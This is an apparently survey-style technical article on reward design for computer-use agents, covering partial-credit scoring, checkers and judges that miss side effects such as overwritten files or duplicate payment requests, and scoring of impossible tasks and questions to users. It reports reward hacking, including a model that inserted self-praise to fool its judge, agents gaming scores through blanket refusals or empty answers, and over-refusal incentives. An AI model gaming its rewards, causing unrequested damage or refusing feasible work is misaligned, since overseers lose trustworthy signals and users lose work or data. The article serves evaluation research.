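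StainFlow calculates one advantage from the checker's outcome and another from the model's step rewards, then adds half of the second to the first. If a group contains both successes and failures, their outcome advantages differ by at least 2. A step in a failed attempt can therefore receive a larger total than a step in a successful one only if its step reward is more than four standard deviations higher. But when all eight attempts fail, their outcome advantages are all zero, and the step rewards alone determine what the agent learns. Partial credit helps most in these groups, but the checker can't correct the model's errors there.

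The weight matters too. Hao and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and 0.5 worked best. In ClawGUI, Tang and colleagues added a judge's step scores to the outcome reward, and success rose from 14.5% to 17.1%, a gain of three tasks out of 117. They changed the training algorithm at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Scripted checks can give partial credit without a judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) uses the share of checks that pass as its reward. This keeps the score reproducible, but it can reward only progress that someone wrote a check for.

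*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives the judge a much larger role in a related problem, training a model to predict how an environment will respond to an action. A judge rates each prediction on five criteria, and for some examples a script also tests whether the prediction is correct. The developers combine the judge's and the script's scores, each out of 25, at a ratio of 9 to 1. If the ratio is a simple weighting, passing the script's test adds 2.5 points, about as much as raising the judge's average rating by 0.56 on its five-point scale.

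The developers included the script partly to limit reward hacking. During training, the model had learned to raise the judge's ratings by inserting praise for its own output, such as statements that an operation had succeeded. The developers also told the judge to require exact matches for predictable content and separated the prediction from the model's reasoning. They introduced these measures together, so the results don't show how much a script with a tenth of the weight limits reward hacking by itself.

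## Side effects that a success score does not see

A reward can correctly score whether the agent did the task and still miss damage it did along the way. Suppose the folder in the March task already contains budget.pdf, the only copy of February's report. When the agent exports the workbook, Calc suggests the same name and asks whether to replace the existing file. If the agent clicks Replace instead of cancelling and typing a new name, it destroys February's report. The checker described earlier gives a 1 either way, because it checks only for a sheet named March and a valid PDF.

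GRPO therefore does not reinforce the careful attempt more than the hasty one, and it may reinforce it less, because typing a new name takes extra actions that can each go wrong. Suppose the agent replaces the file in half of its attempts and renames the export in the other half, and earns a 1 in 90% of the attempts that replace and 80% of those that rename. The mean reward is 0.85, and the average advantage is about +0.14 for replacing and −0.14 for renaming, so training would teach the agent to overwrite files.

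### Checkers that accept unrequested changes

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) uses mutation testing to examine whether the two benchmarks' checkers detect unrequested changes. Each test adds one such change to a correct solution.

AppWorld has 750 tasks in simplified versions of nine everyday apps, according to *ProST* (2025). Its agents call the apps through code instead of the screen, but its checkers read saved state, as many GUI checkers do. In one task, the agent must request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a dinner. The tests check which database tables changed, whether old requests are unchanged, and whether each new request matches an expected share. They don't count the new requests, so a run passes even if it bills one coworker twice.

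Abrich repeated the last step of the solution in 48 tasks. The repetition added data in five of the 16 task templates, and the tests accepted the result in two of those five. An added test that counts the new records rejected all six faulty runs and accepted the six correct ones.

WorkArena's safeguard against this problem often fails. A script in the web page sets a flag when someone changes a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the checker ran only after submission, it passed all 36 runs with an extra field changed. When it ran after every entry, it still passed all eight runs in which a text or reference field was the last one filled. A repaired copy that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 faulty runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

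Neither checker accepted a run with missing or wrong work. WorkArena's checkers also had perfect precision in AgentRewardBench, but that figure measured only whether the agent had reached the goal. A checker with perfect precision can therefore still miss side effects.

These results show that the checkers have gaps, but not how often agents make the mistakes the checkers miss. Abrich chose the edits after reading the checkers' code, and runs a company that makes tools for checking the effects of automated actions. Agents do make this kind of mistake. In AppWorld's published baseline data, 249 runs created a payment request and 29 of those sent the same request twice, although all 29 failed the task. An agent may repeat an action when it can't tell whether the first try worked.

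If a trained agent did produce the accepted duplicate, the reward wouldn't discourage it. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses the fraction of AppWorld tests passed as its training reward, so the duplicate would earn the maximum reward.

### How well judges notice side effects

A judge can look for damage that no script anticipated. AgentRewardBench (Lù et al.) also compared judges with experts on whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. The table gives some of the results, with the last column calculated from the reported precision and recall.

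| Judge | View of the final page | Precision | Recall | Harmless attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 6.5% | 31.9% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | Screenshot | 6.6% | 31.9% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | Accessibility tree | 7.2% | 70.8% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | Neither | 7.2% | 76.4% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 7.7% | 91.7% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 14.1% | 44.4% | 19% |

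Precision is low partly because side effects are rare. The recall figures are consistent with side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test attempts, or 6.5%, so a judge that flagged every attempt would have a precision of 6.5%. Even a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would reach only 56%.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. Given a screenshot, GPT-4o mini flagged harmful and harmless attempts at the same rate, which is no better than chance. GPT-4o found nearly all the side effects because it flagged most attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did distinguish the two groups but missed more than half of the harmful attempts.

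The experts' side-effect labels may also be unreliable. They had to judge what *could* cause a side effect, which leaves room for interpretation, and the researchers reported agreement between annotators only for success.

Newer judges still perform poorly on side effects. For *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record pairs of similar computer tasks, then swapped the instructions so that each recording showed competent work on the wrong request. In 232 cases, the recorded actions met the goal but also included something harmful, risky or unwanted. GPT-5.5, run through Codex, did best on these cases, but according to Abrich it correctly identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of them.

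That figure counts only the attempts that the judge both rejected and classified as having a side effect. GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of the failed attempts in the benchmark's harder set, so it probably rejected many of the 232 for another stated reason. Such rejections are good enough for a pass-or-fail reward, but not for a separate penalty on side effects.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, passed some harmful attempts outright, including one that published changelog text nobody had requested and another that posted a project update to a company-wide Slack channel instead of the intended one. Both attempts produced the kind of output requested, so rejecting them required the judge to detect an extra action or a wrong audience.

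### The Universal Verifier's separate search

The Universal Verifier's rubric is written from the instruction alone, so it can list what the user wants but not every way an agent might cause trouble. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* gives the example of a user who wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor on two websites, and an agent that added the sensor to a shopping cart. A sensible rubric for a comparison task would not include "did not put the product in the cart".

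The verifier therefore searches the attempt again after scoring the rubric, looking for unrequested actions that had a material effect and that the existing criteria haven't penalized. It can add a criterion for each one. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, such an action almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it lowers the process score only in proportion to its seriousness.

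Suppose the rubric for the March task has three criteria worth 3 points each, and the agent earns all 9 points. If the verifier detects the lost report and adds a fourth criterion worth 3 points, the process score falls to 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 and the outcome reward falls from 1 to 0. An agent trained only on the outcome would get the same score for this attempt as for doing nothing, but the two would have different process scores.

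The Universal Verifier found between 2 and 20 side effects per thousand attempts, depending on the agent and the benchmark. The rate in AgentRewardBench was about 65 per thousand, but its definition included actions that could cause harm, whether or not they did. The human labels used to test the Universal Verifier cover only process and outcome, so they can't show how many side effects it misses. The verifier also depends on the screenshots. If none of them shows Calc's warning about the existing file, the recording contains no evidence that February's report was lost.

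### Comparing the state before and after

A script can find that loss without anticipating it, by comparing everything on the machine with its state before the attempt. Developers list the changes the task permits and treat any other change as a side effect:

```
before the attempt
    record a hash of every file in /home/user

after the attempt
    record the hashes again
    changes = files added, deleted or altered

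permitted
    budget.ods altered
    one PDF added to /home/user/reports

score
    if changes includes anything not permitted: return 0
    otherwise run the usual checker
```

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes when the contents do. Replacing budget.pdf counts as altering a file instead of adding one, so the attempt scores 0.

The list permits changes to budget.ods, so an agent could delete every figure in it without failing this test. Similarly, a check of which tables changed would miss the extra request in AppWorld's payment task, because that request is in a table that was supposed to change. To catch these side effects, the script would also need to compare cells or records.

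Structured data makes side effects easier to detect. CUA-Gym's mock web applications return a list of changes, so a checker can look for the requested change and reject any others. Wang and colleagues keep each session separate so that parallel attempts don't add changes to one another's lists. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo and Zhuravel (2026) similarly define success by the expected change in the environment's state, for 224 tasks on copies of workplace software.

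Several things can make the comparison wrong:

- Programs change files by themselves. Opening Calc can update a list of recent documents, and new records get their own timestamps and ID numbers. Developers can ignore these places, but then they won't see damage there.
- A task can have several valid end states. If the user doesn't say where to store a backup, a short list of permitted changes will reject reasonable choices.
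- The snapshot may be incomplete. The script above reads one folder, so it would miss a changed system setting or a deleted record on a company's server.
- Some effects leave the machine. A mock email service keeps a record of a sent message, but restoring a virtual machine doesn't recall a message sent from a real account.

If an action can't be undone, it is safer to check it beforehand. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a system that first asks a model whether the agent's next action clearly serves the user's original request.

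A permitted change can also cause harm. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on hazards they can detect only by combining two harmless-looking facts, in areas such as allergies and medication. If one screen lists a nut allergy and the agent uses another screen to order a meal containing nuts, the order is still the kind of change the user requested. It would pass a state comparison unless someone had written a rule about the allergy.

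### Combining both methods on phones

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines state comparison with a judge to detect unsafe behavior by phone agents. After each step, a script hashes information about the phone's system files, such as their size and modification time, and searches the screen's text for sensitive content such as card numbers. A vision-language model separately examines the screenshots and actions. In the main experiments, an attempt counts as unsafe if either part flags it.

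The test set, MobileRisk, contains 102 unsafe and 102 safe attempts. Besides side effects, it covers malicious users and hidden instructions on the screen. When GPT-4o judged consecutive groups of steps, accuracy was 60.8% with or without the script. The reported F1 scores imply that adding the script raised the number of unsafe attempts caught from 51 to 78, but also raised false alarms from 29 to 56. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding the script raised accuracy from 60.2% to 71.7%, with about 78 unsafe attempts caught and 34 false alarms. This better result is hard to explain, because the script's rules are fixed, yet they added many false alarms with GPT-4o and almost none with Claude.

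Half of MobileRisk's attempts are unsafe, so precision is higher there than it would be in ordinary use. If only 6.5% were unsafe, as in AgentRewardBench, the same error rates would give the Claude version a precision of about 14%.

OS-Harm, a 2025 safety benchmark for computer-use agents, also relies on an automated judge. Lù and colleagues report that its developers validated the judge against human annotations.

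### What a penalty would do to training

The simplest way to use these detectors in training is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever one flags an attempt:

reward = success − λ × (side effect flagged)

In the March example, replacing the file succeeded 10 percentage points more often than renaming the export. Let λ be the penalty for a flagged attempt, d the probability that the detector flags a harmful attempt, and f the probability that it flags a harmless one. Renaming, the careful method, earns a higher average reward only if λ × (d − f) is greater than 0.1. With a perfect state comparison, a penalty just above 0.1 is enough. With a judge that has Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rates in AgentRewardBench, the penalty must be about 0.4. With GPT-4o mini and a screenshot, no penalty would help because d and f are equal.

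A large penalty for side effects can discourage the agent from trying. If a success earns 1 and damage subtracts λ, an agent that succeeds on a hard task 10% of the time and damages something 20% of the time has an average reward of 0.1 − 0.2λ with perfect detection. When λ exceeds 0.5, this average is negative, so doing nothing gives a higher reward.

Setting the reward to 0 after a side effect, as the Universal Verifier's outcome score usually does, avoids that problem because no attempt scores lower than doing nothing. But every false alarm then cancels the reward for a real success. If GPT-4o's false alarms in AgentRewardBench were spread evenly, about 77% of clean successes would lose their reward.

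These calculations show what a penalty could do, but there is little evidence from training. SeekJudge's reward subtracts points for harmful steps, but its reported gains are in task success. Abrich, who trained no agent, proposes training one on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired ones, with the same computing budget, and counting duplicate actions as training proceeds.

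## Rewarding an agent for recognising an impossible task or asking for help

An agent can do everything right and still be unable to finish a task. If the instruction is to rename Sheet2 but the March workbook has only one sheet, the task is impossible and the agent should say so. If the disk is full when the agent exports a PDF, the task is possible but blocked for now by something outside the agent's control, and the agent should report the obstacle or find a way around it. If the user wants the PDF emailed to Kevin and Kevin's address isn't on the computer, the agent should ask for it, because only the user can supply it. A checker that rewards only finished work gives 0 to an agent that correctly reports a problem or asks for help, the same score as giving up for no reason.

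### How OSWorld scores impossible tasks

Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, 30 (8.1%) are impossible because they involve features that the software has dropped or that users only imagined. An agent gets a reward of 1 for ending one of these tasks with the FAIL action, and 0 for ending a possible task that way. The scorer has to check for this action because the right final state for an impossible task is usually the starting state, which an agent that did nothing would also leave behind.

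An agent that declared FAIL on every task would score 8.1%. In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model and input, and 21 scored lower, including all six that used only screenshots. They noticed that some agents, such as Gemini-Pro with screenshots, gave up easily and earned undeserved credit on the impossible tasks. For today's much stronger agents, the upper limit matters more, because an agent that never declares FAIL can't score above 91.9%. In ZeroGUI, Yang and colleagues report results both with and without the 30 impossible tasks, which helps show whether a gain comes from completing more tasks or from declaring FAIL more often.

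An agent can pass impossible tasks by doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that always returns an empty response on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It passed 38% of them, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response to these as correct even though the agent had looked up neither the ticket nor the rules. If the benchmark required an explicit FAIL, empty responses would no longer pass, but an agent that answered FAIL to every task would still pass the impossible ones.

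The labels can also be wrong. XLANG Lab had marked some OSWorld tasks as impossible because it expected the agent to use a single application, but they could be done with several. Another task asks the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is unavailable, so the agent could reasonably report either success or failure. Impossible tasks can also be labelled as possible. In the task that Dong and colleagues found to require a battery percentage from a machine without battery information, an agent that correctly declared FAIL would have scored 0.

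### When refusing pays

Let q be the probability, as far as the agent can tell, that the task is impossible, and let s be its chance of success if the task is possible. With a reward of 1 for a correct refusal or a correct completion and 0 for anything else, the average rewards are:

refusing = q

trying = (1 − q) × s

An agent gets more reward on average by refusing a task when the task is more likely to be impossible than the agent is to complete it. If q is the probability that the task is impossible and s is the agent's success rate on possible tasks, refusing is better when q is greater than s ÷ (1 + s). This threshold is about 33% for an agent that solves half of the possible tasks and about 9% for one that solves a tenth of them.

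Before the agent has looked at anything, q is the share of impossible tasks in the training set. With OSWorld's mix, refusing everything gets more reward than trying everything if the agent solves fewer than about 8.8% of the possible tasks. If a third of the tasks were impossible, that threshold would rise to half. This reward doesn't penalise looking around first, so a good agent would search the menus before deciding. But an agent that seldom learns anything from searching could still end up refusing immediately.

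A penalty λ for wrong refusals changes the average reward for refusing to q − λ × (1 − q) and raises the threshold to (s + λ) ÷ (1 + s + λ):

| Success rate on possible tasks | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 38% | 52% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 47% | 58% | 66% |

The penalty affects weak agents most, because they have the most to gain from giving up. Penalizing an agent for continuing an impossible task would lower the threshold again.

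The penalty also lets GRPO discourage wrong refusals on possible tasks that the agent never solves. Without it, a wrong refusal and a sincere failed attempt at such a task both score 0, so the group gives no training signal. If one of eight attempts at an impossible task ends in a refusal, however, that refusal gets an advantage of +2.65. Training on impossible tasks therefore makes the agent refuse possible ones too, and only tasks that it sometimes solves give wrong refusals a negative advantage. With a penalty of 0.5, a group of eight failures that includes two refusals would give each refusal an advantage of −1.73 and each of the other attempts +0.58.

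### Agents that press on, and training sets that let them

Many agents have the opposite problem and keep working on tasks they can't complete. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) turns solvable tasks into impossible ones by removing a tool that the task depends on. Its agents call tools directly instead of operating a screen. The best of nine models kept going in 23.5% of the impossible tasks, often using two to five times as many tokens as it would have used by stopping early. Dividing the work among several agents lowered the rate to as little as 2.6%. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), agents also often ignored signs that a field, product or repository the user asked for didn't exist, although they could have reported the problem or messaged the user.

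Removing a tool doesn't guarantee that a task is impossible. GPT-5.5 passed 223 of the altered tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 460. Either the models found another way to complete them or the benchmarks' checks accepted incorrect work.

A training set made only of solvable tasks can't correct this. CUA-Gym requires each checker to give a finished state a score of 1, but an impossible task has no finished state. It also later drops tasks that no trial run solves. Refusing is never right in the tasks that remain, so reinforcement learning can only make refusals rarer. Any skill at recognizing impossible tasks has to come from the base model. Relabeling the discarded tasks as impossible wouldn't work, because some of them are just too hard for the model that tried them.

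For ZeroGUI, Yang and colleagues have a model write some deliberately impossible tasks, which the agent must answer with FAIL. Another option is to pair each impossible task with a possible one, for example by giving the instruction to rename Sheet2 in one workbook that has a Sheet2 and in another that doesn't. The agent would have to look at the workbook to know which response is right. But half of the tasks would then be impossible, so an agent that always refused without looking would score higher than one that always tried without looking, unless wrong refusals carried a penalty.

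A judge could also estimate whether a task is possible. SeekJudge rates how infeasible and how ambiguous the goal is, but Wan and colleagues leave out both scores during reinforcement learning because they are the same for every attempt in a group. The infeasibility score could still affect learning if it counted only for attempts that refuse. For example, a refusal could receive the judge's estimate of the probability that the task is impossible as its reward, while other attempts receive their usual scores.

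### Obstacles outside the agent's control

Labelling a task as possible or impossible in advance can't account for obstacles that come and go. XLANG Lab lists CAPTCHAs, blocked network addresses and regional restrictions among OSWorld's problems. The affected tasks are labelled possible, so an agent that meets a CAPTCHA and declares FAIL scores 0. XLANG mostly tried to remove the obstacles by using proxies and replacing heavily protected websites with similar ones. This makes the scores fairer, but the benchmark then tests less of how an agent responds when a site blocks it. In training, if an obstacle stops only some of a group's attempts at a task, those attempts get a negative advantage because of bad luck.

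The Universal Verifier addresses this by scoring process and outcome separately. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* distinguishes problems the agent could have avoided from those it couldn't. Giving up after one failed attempt lowers the process score, but being blocked by a login page without credentials, a discontinued product or a sold-out date doesn't.

| What the agent did | Process | Outcome |
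|---|---|---|
| Met an obstacle, reported it clearly and tried no alternative | Success | Failure |
| Got around the obstacle and delivered the right result | Success | Success |
| Made a claim that the screenshots contradict | Loses points | Failure |
| Stopped before a purchase that the user hadn't authorized | Success | Success |
| Stopped before a purchase that the user had authorized | Failure | Failure |
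| Asked the user for information missing from the instruction | Success | Success |
| Guessed the missing information and got it wrong | Loses points | Failure |

An agent that honestly reports an obstacle gets an outcome score of 0, the same as one that falsely claims success, because neither gives the user what they wanted. Training on the outcome score alone wouldn't teach an agent to report obstacles. Under the process score, an agent that stops at the obstacle already earns full credit, so it gains nothing by looking for another route.

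Adding the outcome and process scores with unequal weights would rank these responses sensibly. If the reward were the outcome score plus 0.2 times the process score, an agent would earn 1.2 for reaching the goal by another route, 0.2 for an honest report, and 0.1 for a false claim with a process score of 0.5. The verifier's developers don't report training an agent on either score, so this is untested.

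The choice of score changes whether many attempts pass. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, GPT-5 passed on process in 63.5% of its attempts and on outcome in 39.9%, so at least 23.6% passed only on process. Not all of these attempts met an obstacle, because an attempt can pass on process while losing up to a fifth of the points. People also find process harder to judge. Before the Browserbase annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.45 for process and 0.57 for outcome.

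### Scoring questions to the user

*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether phone agents ask for missing information. For 45 of the benchmark's 201 tasks, people wrote a complete instruction, removed an essential detail such as an email address, and made sure the detail wasn't stored on the phone. The agent can question a simulated user, played by GPT-4.1, which has the missing detail and is told to refuse unrelated requests. The agent then has to finish the task, and a scripted check scores the result.

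Agents often guess instead of asking for help. One user wanted the driving distance from their hometown to Tianjin, and the agent entered Shanghai without asking where the user came from.

The success rate doesn't penalize needless questions, except that each one uses one of the 50 permitted steps. Kong and colleagues therefore report a separate measure, User Interaction Quality. On each of the 45 tasks, the agent scores 1 divided by the number of questions it asked if it succeeds, and 0 if it fails or never asks. The measure is the total of these scores divided by the sum of 45 and the number of other tasks in which the agent asked anything.

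The table shows results for three models from 2025, each paired with a small model that located buttons on the screen.

| Model | Success, ordinary screen tasks | Success, tasks that need a question | Questions per task that needs one | Interaction quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 62.2% | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% | 37.8% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 24.4% | 0.36 | 0.19 |

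Gemini did best on ordinary tasks and worst on the 45 that needed a question. It averaged 0.36 questions per task on those 45, so it asked nothing in at least 29 of them. GPT-5 asked more readily, but sometimes when it didn't need to. It succeeded on 28 of the 45 tasks. If each success took one question, its quality score of 0.40 implies that it also asked in about 25 of the 156 tasks that didn't require it.

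The measure is a flawed guide to good behavior. If an instruction lacks two details and the agent asks for them one at a time, it gets half credit even though both questions were useful. In a task that needs no question, an agent that interrupts ten times gets the same penalty as one that interrupts once.

Some later work omits this part of the benchmark. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) uses only the 117 tasks that need no simulated user, and the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* compares models on the same subset. But the Qwen report also introduces MobileWorld-Real, which has 409 tasks on real phones. In these tasks, the agent may have to ask for missing details or hand the phone to the user for a step such as logging in again.

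These benchmarks measure asking, but they don't show what happens when an agent is trained with a reward for it. If the reward were MobileWorld's success score alone, an agent could ask a question in every task and lose almost no reward. A small penalty κ for each question would discourage unnecessary ones. Suppose a necessary detail is missing with probability m, the agent can't succeed without it, and the agent succeeds with probability s when it has all the details. Asking then raises the expected reward when m × s is greater than κ. With s at 0.5 and a penalty of 0.05, the agent should ask when the chance that something is missing exceeds 10%.

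Whether the attempt continues after the question also matters. The Universal Verifier can count a question as a success even if nobody answers it. Asking then works like refusing. The agent does better to ask than to attempt the task whenever the judge is more likely to find the instruction incomplete than the agent is to finish. With MobileWorld's simulated user, the agent gets no reward for a question until it has used the answer to complete the task.
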